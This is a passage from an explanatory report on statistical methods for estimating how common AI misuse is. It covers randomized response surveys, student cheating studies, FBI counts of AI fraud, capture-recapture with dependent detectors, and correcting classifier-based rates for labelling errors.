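1. The respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "I have used a chatbot to write a scam message", and otherwise on "I have never used a chatbot to write a scam message".
2. The respondent says only "yes, that's true of me" or "no".
3. The researcher never learns which statement the person answered, but knows p and can work backwards from the total.

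Let π be the true share of people who have written such a message and λ the share who answer yes. A yes can come from a scammer whose spinner landed on the first statement or from an innocent person whose spinner landed on the second:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 34% of people say yes, then π = (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.10, so 10% of them have written a scam message with a chatbot. A yes reveals little about any individual. Of the 34% who say yes, only 7 percentage points are scammers, so someone who says yes has about a 21% chance of being one. (With p at 0.5 the privacy would be perfect and the survey useless, because everyone would say yes half the time and the formula would divide by zero.)

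This protection is expensive. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* shows that the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much it would differ from one sample to the next, has two parts. One comes from sampling and the other from the spinner:

variance = π(1 − π) / n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²]

In the example, the first part is 0.09 / n, which is the entire variance of a direct question, and the second is about 1.31 / n. The total is nearly sixteen times the variance of a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for a direct question and about 7 for Warner's design. For rare misuse, the required sample is prohibitively large. If the true rate were 0.1%, getting the margin down to 0.1 points would take about five million respondents.

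The method also relies on people following the instructions. Some will answer "no" whatever the spinner shows, because "no" feels safer. If only 5% of respondents do this, the share of "yes" answers falls from 34% to 32.3%, and the estimate falls from 10% to less than 6%. If 12% do it, the estimate falls just below zero.

### List experiments and the crosswise model

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher randomly divides the respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements about bicycles, pets and part-time jobs. The other sees the same four plus "I have used ChatGPT to cheat". If the first group averages 1.5 true statements and the second 1.6, then about 10% of people have cheated.

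According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to test language models, the method assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people give the true total. Giving the true total is hard for someone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does.

List experiments are even noisier than Warner's spinner, because the harmless statements add variation unrelated to cheating. If the number of true statements typically varies by about one from person to person, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An estimate of 10% would then be compatible with no cheating.

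The crosswise model needs neither a spinner nor a second group. The respondent reads two statements, such as "My mother's birthday is in January, February or March" and "I have used a chatbot to write a scam message", and says whether their answers are the same (both true or both false) or different. About a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, so p is 0.25. Warner's formula then gives the estimate, with λ now the share who say "the same". If that share is 70%, the estimate is again 10%.

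A nervous respondent has no obviously safe answer here, which removes the main reason to disobey. But careless answers distort the model's estimates. People who tick a box at random choose "the same" half the time, so the formula estimates that 50% of them are scammers. If 5% of respondents tick at random and nobody has ever written a scam message, the survey will still give an estimate of 2.5%. List experiments have the same weakness. People who pick a number at random, from 0 to 4 in one group and from 0 to 5 in the other, average half a statement more in the second group, which also produces an estimate of 50%.

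Indirect methods are hard to validate because researchers can seldom check individual answers. Comparing an indirect method with a direct question and trusting whichever finds more misconduct is reasonable if people only ever hide misconduct, but random answers also raise a low estimate. Lensvelt-Mulders, a survey methodologist, judges randomized response more valid than direct questions despite its larger errors. That judgement is easier to accept for Warner's original design, where the most obvious way to disobey the instructions, always saying no, makes the estimate too low. With the crosswise model, a higher estimate is weaker evidence that people answered honestly.

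A better test is to ask about something whose true total is known, such as how many people voted in an election. Another is to include a statement that is true of almost nobody. If a crosswise survey finds that 3% of respondents have been to the Moon, its finding that 4% have written scam messages deserves little trust.

### Students who cheat

Surveys have measured student cheating more than any other kind of AI misuse, probably because students are easy to find and many of them cheat.

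In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) asked Vietnamese undergraduates about cheating with ChatGPT, both directly and through a list experiment. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated. The list experiment's estimate was 23.7%, according to *Research*, an article on the study in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet. If the second figure is right, only about 40% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly.

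Careless answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because about a third of the students would have had to pick a number at random to turn a true rate of 9.6% into an estimate of 23.7%. Sampling error could account for some of it, since list experiments are noisy, but Nguyen and Goto's conclusion that students conceal this behaviour seems sound. The ratio between the two rates is much less certain, and it comes from one country in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

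The largest survey, published in *Science* in May 2026, covered more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Igor Chirikov, one of its authors, told UC Berkeley writer Kapoor that the team used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly. At least 9% of students who used generative AI had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

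News reports are unclear about which students the 9% covers. The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university* (2026) gives the figure without limiting it to students who used AI. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so 9% of users would be about 6% of all respondents.

The survey is also old. Students answered it in spring 2024, and Chirikov said it already feels "from a past life". In Britain, the share of undergraduates who use AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in December 2025, according to a survey of 1,054 students reported in The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. If American students also use AI more widely and more often now, the share who cheat with it has probably grown, although Chirikov cautions that frequent use may not cause cheating.

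Asking people directly about AI misuse produces a wide range of estimates. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot survey, more than a quarter of students admitted to AI plagiarism. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes an Edinburgh Napier University survey in which 5.2% of habitual users said they turned to AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they weren't allowed to. But only 67% of those who used AI for their degree said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, so a third did not rule it out. The same survey could support a headline figure of 5% or one several times higher, depending on which answers are counted as misuse.

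| Survey | Respondents | How it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnamese undergraduates | Directly | 9.6% had cheated with ChatGPT |
| Nguyen and Goto | Vietnamese undergraduates | List experiment | 23.7% had cheated with ChatGPT |
| *Science* study | US students who used AI | Indirect method | At least 9% had cheated with AI |
| Programming pilot | Programming students | Directly | More than 25% admitted AI plagiarism |
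| Edinburgh Napier | Habitual AI users | Directly | 5.2% mostly or always used AI when forbidden |

These figures can't show a trend, because they differ in population, wording and threshold as well as date. Even the word "cheating" affects the answers. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) left the word out of its list of uses, because students might be reluctant to describe themselves that way, and asked how ethical they felt their use was. But a student who feels their use was ethical may still have broken a rule. Chirikov similarly noted that his own survey could count only students who realised that their use of AI was not allowed.

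Other researchers have applied the indirect designs to narrower questions. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (2025) used randomized response to estimate cheating in exams. Newton (2025) used a modified list experiment in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* and found that most students surveyed used generative AI and that almost all of them often faced assessments vulnerable to cheating.

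### Confessions with a name attached

Many academic journals ask authors to declare whether they used AI, which is in effect a self-report survey without anonymity. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed any AI use.

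He and Bu also looked for statistical signs of AI in the writing and found one disclosure for every 40 papers with such signs, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). If their test is accurate, authors disclose about 2.5% of AI use, a far smaller share than direct questioning revealed among Vietnamese students. The true share would be higher if the test wrongly flags human writing, and lower if it misses lightly edited text.

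Neither the 0.1% nor the other 39 papers in 40 can serve as a misuse rate. Nearly all the journals allow AI for writing and editing, so the only possible breach is failing to declare it. He and Bu think authors may be unsure how much use requires a declaration. Authors may also fear that reviewers will think less of their work. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% by early 2025, which could mean more authors were using AI, more were willing to say so, or both.

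### The FBI's first count of AI fraud

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people can report online crime. Its records have some of the strengths and weaknesses of a victim survey, but they include only people who choose to complain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes the center's first count of AI-related complaints. There were 22,364 (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses).

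The FBI counts a complaint as "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. This seems to include a victim who paid for a worthless "AI trading robot" that contained no AI, and it leaves out anyone who lost money to a cloned voice and thought it was real. Every complaint is also supposed to have exactly one type of crime, so the types should add up to the FBI's total, but they fall short of it, at about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

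Dividing the number of such crimes reported by the share of victims who report them gives an estimate of the total. *The FBI Counted AI Fraud for the First Time*, an online article from Live in the Future, cites a 2017 Federal Trade Commission survey which found that 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government agency. For comparison, the table also uses the share of property crimes reported to the police in 2024, which was 30.5%.

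| Reporting rate | Implied AI-related cases | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (consumer fraud, 2017) | 466,000 | $18.6 billion |
| 30.5% (property crime, 2024) | 73,000 | $2.9 billion |

The first row is the better match for the offence, but it assumes that people who mention AI report at the same rate as fraud victims did in 2017, and that everyone who complains to the government complains to IC3. If some go only to other agencies, the true number of cases is higher. The estimate of losses also assumes that unreported frauds cost as much as reported ones, which is probably false. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, and someone who loses that much has more reason to complain than someone who loses $200. The $18.6 billion is therefore probably too high even if the number of cases is right.

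*Live in the Future* multiplies the AI-related losses reported to the FBI by ten, as a rough allowance for unreported and unrecognised cases, and arrives at $9 billion. It then divides this by the $21 billion in losses from all complaints and concludes that AI accounts for 43% of internet crime. But the $9 billion includes an estimate of unreported losses and the $21 billion does not. If people report AI fraud as often as other fraud, scaling up both figures leaves the share at 4.3%.

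### Victims who can't tell

Dividing the number of complaints by a reporting rate corrects for victims who stayed silent, but not for those who complained without knowing that a criminal had used AI. Surveys have the same problem, since victims can't report AI use they don't know about.

According to the FBI, investment scams with a reported link to AI cost $632 million, while investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion. This gap doesn't show whether victims overlook AI, because it would be the same if they recognised every use of AI and 93% of the losses had nothing to do with it. The FBI nevertheless says the gap shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

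The phishing complaints are more suggestive, because only 803 of 191,561 (0.4%) mention AI, compared with 6% of complaints about investment scams. Victims have almost no way to tell that a model wrote a phishing message, whereas an investment scam may use a fake video of a celebrity, which they can later come to suspect. This probably explains much of the difference, but nobody can use it to work out the true share of phishing that involves AI.

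Surveys can also err in the other direction. Live in the Future cites a survey of 12,000 consumers in six countries by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls. One in four Americans surveyed said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year, and 24% said they couldn't confidently tell a cloned voice from a real one. Some people will have mistaken an ordinary recorded message for a deepfake, and others will have spoken to a convincing clone without suspecting it. The survey also counts calls in which the recipient lost no money, so its result can't be compared with the FBI's count of complaints.

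A victim survey would do better to ask people about the fraud itself and let experts judge whether AI was used. Respondents could say whether they lost money and forward any messages or recordings they still have. Even experts would struggle with short texts, but they would apply the same standard to every case.

### Sexual deepfakes

Surveys could be especially useful for sexual deepfakes of classmates, colleagues and former partners. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, reviews incident databases, hotline figures, victim surveys and press reports, and ranks these images as the largest category of deepfake harm by number of victims. In the South Korean school cases of 2024, which involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, the images spread mainly through encrypted messages. Raza argues that this secrecy leads to undercounting.

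More than 80% of the suspects identified in South Korea were minors. A survey of adults would have missed most of them, so researchers who want to count makers need to question teenagers, which usually requires the agreement of schools and parents. The teenagers would have to admit to something that may be a crime. Indirect survey designs protect them, but would need very large samples if only one or two in a hundred had done it.

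Victims have less reason to lie, but many won't know that an image exists, and shame can keep others silent. The FBI lists shame, fear and confusion as reasons people don't report sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures. It still received more than 75,000 submissions about that crime in 2025.

Asking victims and makers in the same survey would provide a rough check. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pupils say a schoolmate has made such an image of them, and 20 admit to making one. Either each maker had about ten victims or most makers are lying. Asking the admitted makers how many people they targeted could help show which.

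### When 1% of the answers are false

Some people give false answers as a joke, others misread the question, and others click through without reading. These errors hardly matter when misuse is common. If 1% of students who didn't cheat wrongly say they did, a true rate of 24% would be measured as about 25%.

False admissions make surveys unreliable for measuring rare misuse, just as false alarms do for classifiers. Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey and 10 of them, or 0.1%, have used AI to write malware. If all 10 admit it and 1% of the others falsely say yes, there will be 10 true admissions and about 100 false ones. The survey's estimate will be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If nobody had written malware, the estimate would be 1.0%. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher would have to know the rate of false answers to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a larger sample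 would not help with that.

False denials would barely offset this. Even if half of the 10 malware writers denied writing malware, the total would fall only from 110 to 105. Pepper and Petrie describe this problem in surveys of people who say they used a gun in self-defence and surveys that screen for people with disabilities.

Researchers can remove some false answers by asking people who say yes which tool they used, when, and what the program did, then discarding accounts that make no sense. Questions with an obvious answer can identify people who aren't reading. But together these checks would have to remove about nine in ten false admissions, and no true ones, just to leave equal numbers of each.

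Non-response also makes survey estimates uncertain. In the 2025 American victim survey, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of eligible people in those households did, so the survey covered about 41% of the people it was meant to. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that answered less often, such as young men, but they can't correct for differences that aren't recorded. If 10% of respondents to a survey with this response rate have been victims of AI fraud, the true rate is about 7% when non-respondents were half as likely to be victims, and about 16% when they were twice as likely.

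Surveys can miss some misusers entirely. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia, which use trafficked people as forced labour. A household survey in the United States will not interview the scammers, but it can interview their victims. Self-report surveys therefore suit misuse by ordinary people, such as students, while victim surveys suit professional fraud. Neither helps much when someone has asked an AI about pathogens but has not yet harmed anyone.

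McCleary, Wiebe and Turbow, whose paper Pepper and Petrie summarise, recommend sampling from a list of the specific group of interest instead of using general surveys to screen for rare events. For AI fraud, this could mean interviewing a random sample of people who have told their bank about a scam. Far fewer of the answers would be false, but the sample would leave out victims who told nobody, who are the people a survey is supposed to find.

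## Do detectors miss cases independently of one another?

Capture-recapture needs only two lists and the number of people who appear on both, so it doesn't require honest answers or access to private conversations. But the number on both lists depends on how the detectors work as well as on how many people there are to find.

In the earlier example, company A banned 400 members of a fraud network and company B banned 300, and the overlap of 60 gave an estimate of 2,000. Suppose the network really does have 2,000 members and only the overlap changes:

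- If the companies exchange tips, B will ban more of the people A has already caught. An overlap of 120 halves the estimate to 1,000.
- If A looks for fake investment schemes and B for romance scams, they will mostly catch different people. An overlap of 15 raises the estimate to 8,000.

The estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though the network and the number of bans are the same in both cases. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. The odds ratio is about 3.4 in the first case (positive dependence) and 0.18 in the second (negative dependence).

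Neither company could ever catch members who use only models on their own computers, so the estimate leaves them out whatever the overlap.

### Why estimates are usually too low

Tips are a common problem in medicine, where one clinic refers patients to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such patients "precaptured" and show that referrals can seriously bias estimates. Adding a third list may not help, because referrals often break the assumption behind the standard three-list model. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* reports simulations in which a log-linear model fully corrected for referrals when they were the only complication, but gave too low an estimate in the most complex scenario.

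Lists can also depend on each other when the companies never communicate, because some people are easier to catch than others. Suppose half the network is careless and half is careful:

| | Members | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,000 | 360 | 250 | 90 |
| Careful | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 92 |

Within each half, the lists are independent. For example, A catches 36% of all careless members and 36% of the careless members on B's list. But the formula estimates a total of only 400 × 300 / 92 ≈ 1,304. Most people on B's list are careless, so A has caught 31% of the people on that list, compared with 20% of the whole network. The formula uses 31% as A's detection probability, so its estimate of the network's size is too low.

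If a and b are a member's chances of being caught by A and by B, the estimate is roughly:

N / (1 + covariance of a and b / (average a × average b))

The covariance is positive when the people who are easy for A to catch are also easy for B to catch. This is usual, because someone who reuses an email address or sends thousands of messages is easier for any detector to notice. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example, in which death certificates and hospital discharge records both tend to include the more severe cases of cancer.

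They also analyse three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels, one from a field study, one from two treatment centres and one from a crisis shelter. The lists contain 306 different people. The two-list formula gives a total of 272 when applied to the field study and the shelter, which is impossible because it is fewer than the number of people listed. The other two pairs give 376 and 553. Estimates from all three lists range from 370 to 880, depending on which pairs of lists the model allows to be dependent.

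Negative dependence also occurs in practice. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compares three lists of breast cancer cases. The lists from medical team meetings and a screening programme had an odds ratio of 0.52, and comparing them gave an estimate of 958 cases. Merging those two lists and comparing the merged list with the third, a pathology registry, lowered the estimate to 803.

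The third list made it possible to spot the problem, but many studies don't have one. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies, eight of which compared a hospital database with only one other source.

Field tests don't always show underestimates. In *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation*, nearly all the methods gave estimates below the reference population in two of five periods, but most gave estimates above it in the last. That last reference population probably left out some hard-to-catch individuals, though, so some of the higher estimates may have been closer to the true population than the reference was.

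### The same lists can support different totals

Company A alone caught 340 people, company B alone caught 240, and both caught 60. These counts don't determine how many people both companies missed. An odds ratio of 1 implies 1,360 and an odds ratio of 2 implies 2,720, and either total fits the three counts exactly.

A quantity is "non-identifiable" when even unlimited data of the available kind couldn't determine it. *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) concluded that population size is non-identifiable if some individuals are easier to catch than others, unless the researcher adds further conditions. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) then showed that reasonable models could predict essentially the same data from populations of very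 different sizes.

Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example in which researchers try to catch each animal five times. They don't know how the chance of capture varies between animals, so they try two standard curves, the logit-normal and the beta:

| | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Caught twice | 23.1% | 23.1% |
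| Caught three times | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| Caught four times | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Caught five times | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Animals never caught, for every 100 caught | 83 | 156 |

The percentages are shares of the animals caught at least once. Only an enormous sample could distinguish 16.5% from 16.6%, yet one curve implies almost twice as many unseen animals as the other. In another of Link's examples, two assumptions predict identical data but imply 22 and 15 unseen animals for every 100 caught. Every animal in that example had at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once, so the problem can arise even when every animal can be caught.

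Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that population size can be identifiable within a chosen family of models. Link had already accepted this for beta curves, but pointed out that researchers seldom have grounds for choosing one family over another. If they don't choose one, the data may support only a minimum population size. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) show in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that one type of estimate of the undetected share converges to a lower bound as data accumulate.

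Using more lists does not remove the need for an assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) uses four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together name 4,400 people. Two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, have 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common. Assuming that these two lists are independent gives an estimate of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths. The usual assumption for log-linear models, that there is no interaction among all four lists at once, gives 16,941.

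The 95% interval for the first estimate, 8,074 to 11,308, doesn't include the second. Such intervals account only for chance error, not for error from a wrong assumption. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the first assumption because the two organisations interviewed refugees separately in similar places. But HRW also chose some places because of reports of abuses, which could have made the lists positively dependent. An odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two lists would raise the estimate to 12,942.

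They advise against publishing any estimate if no assumption can be justified for the data. This is stricter than common practice, but it is right for anyone who wants a single number.

### A test on AI agents' logs

Capture-recapture researchers rarely know the true total, but Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the total was known. The study counts the actions of AI agents (programs that use language models to carry out tasks with software tools) rather than misuse, but it shows what happens when records go missing together.

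In the live test, Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of agents working through tickets. A separate ledger counted every action, and the estimator used three incomplete records: the agents' traces, the access logs of the systems they used, and the final state of the environment. The final state didn't show actions that later actions had undone or overwritten. During each run, Theodoro shut down the programs that relayed the traces and access logs for 15 to 45 seconds, so both lost records at once. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from all three records.

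The estimator merged the two logs into one list and compared it with the final state. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and its estimate was typically off by about four actions out of more than 300. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly for timing problems apparently caused by the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, or about 90%, so it is uncertain whether the method meets the study's 90% standard.

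Comparing the two logs with each other gave estimates that were on average 54 actions too low, and the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both logs. The final state worked much better as a second list. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest, so the merged logs and the final state were nearly independent on average.

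In earlier simulations, Theodoro deleted records from complete logs. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true value only 18.7% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so an analyst couldn't have detected the problem from the result. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, the interval contained the true value 55.9% of the time. It was too narrow for losses in blocks, and widening it raised coverage to 95.2%. Losses that depend on the action are harder to correct for, because they bias the estimate itself.

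Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on such an estimate:

1. No trusted counter of every action is available. (If one were, nobody would need an estimate.)
2. Analysts can match records exactly. Matching actions by what they did, instead of by an exact ID, cut coverage from about 95% to 89% in one environment and 40% in another.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it took, and neither loses a batch of actions as a unit. Coverage was 76% when agents could run many actions through a script that no log broke down.
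4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the final state was.
5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

The fifth condition is another form of the independence assumption. An analyst has to check these conditions by examining how the system works, because the estimate can look equally precise whether or not they hold. The live test also covered only one setup, in which nobody was trying to hide anything, whereas people who misuse AI often try to hide it.

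### Estimating less, or assuming less

Defenders of capture-recapture have several ways to reduce its dependence on assumptions that can't be tested. For example, *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes giving up on the total and counting only people whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above a chosen threshold.

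Counting only people whose chance of being caught is above some threshold makes the estimate more stable, because each person caught stands for others like them. Someone with a 50% chance of being caught stands for two people, and someone with a 0.1% chance stands for a thousand, so catching one more such person would raise the estimate by about a thousand. With a threshold of 10%, nobody stands for more than ten. Johndrow and colleagues show that this smaller count can be closer to the true total than a direct estimate of the total. An AI company could use the smaller count to decide how many investigators to hire, but it leaves out the people who hide best, who may be a large share of those never caught.

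Another approach is to group people by covariates, such as age or location, that affect their chance of being caught. Separate estimates for the careless and careful fraudsters would give 360 × 250 / 90 = 1,000 and 40 × 50 / 2 = 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 2,000. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) shows that it can be enough for two lists to be independent among people who have the same covariates and are missing from all the other lists. This is more plausible than independence across the whole population, but it is still an assumption about people who appear on none of the lists.

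Adjusting for covariates also works only if researchers have recorded the right ones. In the simulations of disease reporting, adjusting for age removed the bias that age had caused, but adjusting for distance didn't fully remove the bias caused by location. AI companies don't record how careful a fraudster is, so they can't adjust for it directly.

Some information will also be missing. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, assumes that whether a detail is missing doesn't depend on the detail itself, once the analyst accounts for the lists and the other recorded details. This assumption is doubtful for fraudsters, since someone in an unsupported country has a particular reason to hide their location.

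The most useful remedy for AI misuse is probably to put limits on the dependence and report a range. For two lists, the formula used by Sun and colleagues becomes:

N = people caught + odds ratio × (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both

For the fraud network, that is 640 + 1,360 × the odds ratio:

| Assumed odds ratio | Size of the network |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2,000 |
| 1 to 3 | 2,000 to 4,720 |
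| 1 to 10 | 2,000 to 14,240 |
| 1/3 to 3 | about 1,090 to 4,720 |

Chance error would widen these ranges further. Ruling out negative dependence is valuable even if nobody knows how strong the positive dependence is, because it makes 2,000 a minimum.

Choosing the upper limit is harder, and a limit that looks cautious can be too low. For Brussels, Sun and colleagues tried odds ratios of 1 to 3 for every pair of lists, which gave an interval of 429 to 561 people. But if no pair is negatively dependent, the pair that gave 553 implies a population of at least that size. The odds ratio between the field study and the shelter would then have to be at least 5.1. Ignoring sampling error, the data therefore contradict the upper limit of 3. A limit of 10 avoids the contradiction and gives an interval of 436 to 1,310 people.

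Exposing a bad limit in this way requires at least three lists, so two companies would need outside evidence, such as results from planted test cases.

### Which kinds of AI misuse could qualify

Misuse of a company's own AI agents comes closest to meeting the conditions. If an employee uses an agent to alter invoices, the agent's log, the accounting system's log and the invoices themselves may all record the change, with IDs that link the records. Secretly reading customer files would be harder to count, because it may leave the files unchanged.

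We might be able to estimate a rough minimum for organised fraud by comparing AI companies' records with banks' lists of blocked accounts, if the companies left out cases they found through tips. The two records would rely on different evidence, since banks see money transfers rather than conversations. The fifth condition would probably still fail, because fraudsters who are good at evading AI companies are likely to be good at evading banks too. That would make the estimate too low, which is acceptable for a minimum as long as negative dependence and bad matching don't push it too high.

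For AI-generated child abuse images, hashes reliably match identical files, and police seizures could supply a different kind of list from platform scans. But platforms share hashes, as they share signals through Lantern, so one platform's find can lead to another's. Analysts could address this by counting only finds made before the hashes were shared. Even then, the estimate would leave out images that never left their maker's computer.

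Influence operations are poor candidates for now because few cases are known and investigators read each other's reports. When two companies identify the same operation, one may have found it only because of the other's report.

The method is least suited to misuse that only one detector could detect. If someone asks a chatbot about pathogens and does nothing further, the chatbot's maker may have the only record. Running two classifiers over the same conversations would produce two lists, but both classifiers would probably miss the same carefully worded requests.

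## Are the labels accurate enough when misuse is rare?

A random sample avoids the question of whether detectors miss the same cases, but someone still has to decide which sampled conversations are misuse. When misuse is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they did in Amazon's scans.

### Correcting a rate for labelling errors

Dividing the earlier formula for flags by the number of items gives the apparent rate, which is the share of sampled items that a reviewer or classifier labels as misuse:

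apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

apparent rate − (1 − specificity) = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is how far the apparent rate exceeds the false alarm rate. The denominator is how much the apparent rate would rise if every item changed from innocent to misuse. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence. (Warner's formula for randomized response is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity both equal p.)

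Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are misuse, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations and 9,990 innocent ones. The apparent misuse rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are misuse.

With the exact error rates, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But if the company knows only that specificity is between 98.9% and 99.1%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from −0.01% to 0.21%. The company might conclude that misuse is twice as common as it really is, or that there is none. Sensitivity matters much less here, since any value from 80% to 100% would give a corrected rate between 0.09% and 0.11%.

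When misuse is rare, the variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives far more weight to uncertainty about specificity than to uncertainty about sensitivity. It multiplies the sensitivity term by the square of the true misuse rate, which is one millionth here, and the specificity term by the square of the innocent share, which is nearly one.

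Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 conversations known to be innocent. Getting the corrected rate to within 20% of its value would take about 1.2 million. A company could get the same precision without the classifier by having people label 96,000 randomly chosen conversations, if they made no mistakes.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with a much smaller check. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had given one false positive among 32 people without HIV, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if that study had found no false positives and below zero if it had found two. The standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

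Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos complain in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) that the correction often produces negative rates and that people use it as if they knew a test's accuracy exactly. Allowing for uncertainty about the accuracy can change a result considerably. When a Stanford team gave coronavirus tests to a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% tested positive, and the team estimated the infection rate at 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), widened this range to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly because the test's accuracy could vary between laboratories.

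AI companies have similar trouble measuring rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

The correction is much more reliable when cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to AI agents, and finds security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them. Correcting for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives 26.5%. The two figures are close because the misses and false alarms, each between 4% and 5% of all skills, almost cancel out. The same classifier would be useless for measuring a problem that affects one skill in a thousand, since it would flag nearly 6% of skills even if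 none had the problem.

### Error rates borrowed from another test

The correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on the sample as it did in the test that measured its accuracy. This condition is hard to meet because error rates can vary widely between tests, as they did for Cisco's scanner for malicious skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which used different settings and a different set of skills, it caught 2.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones.

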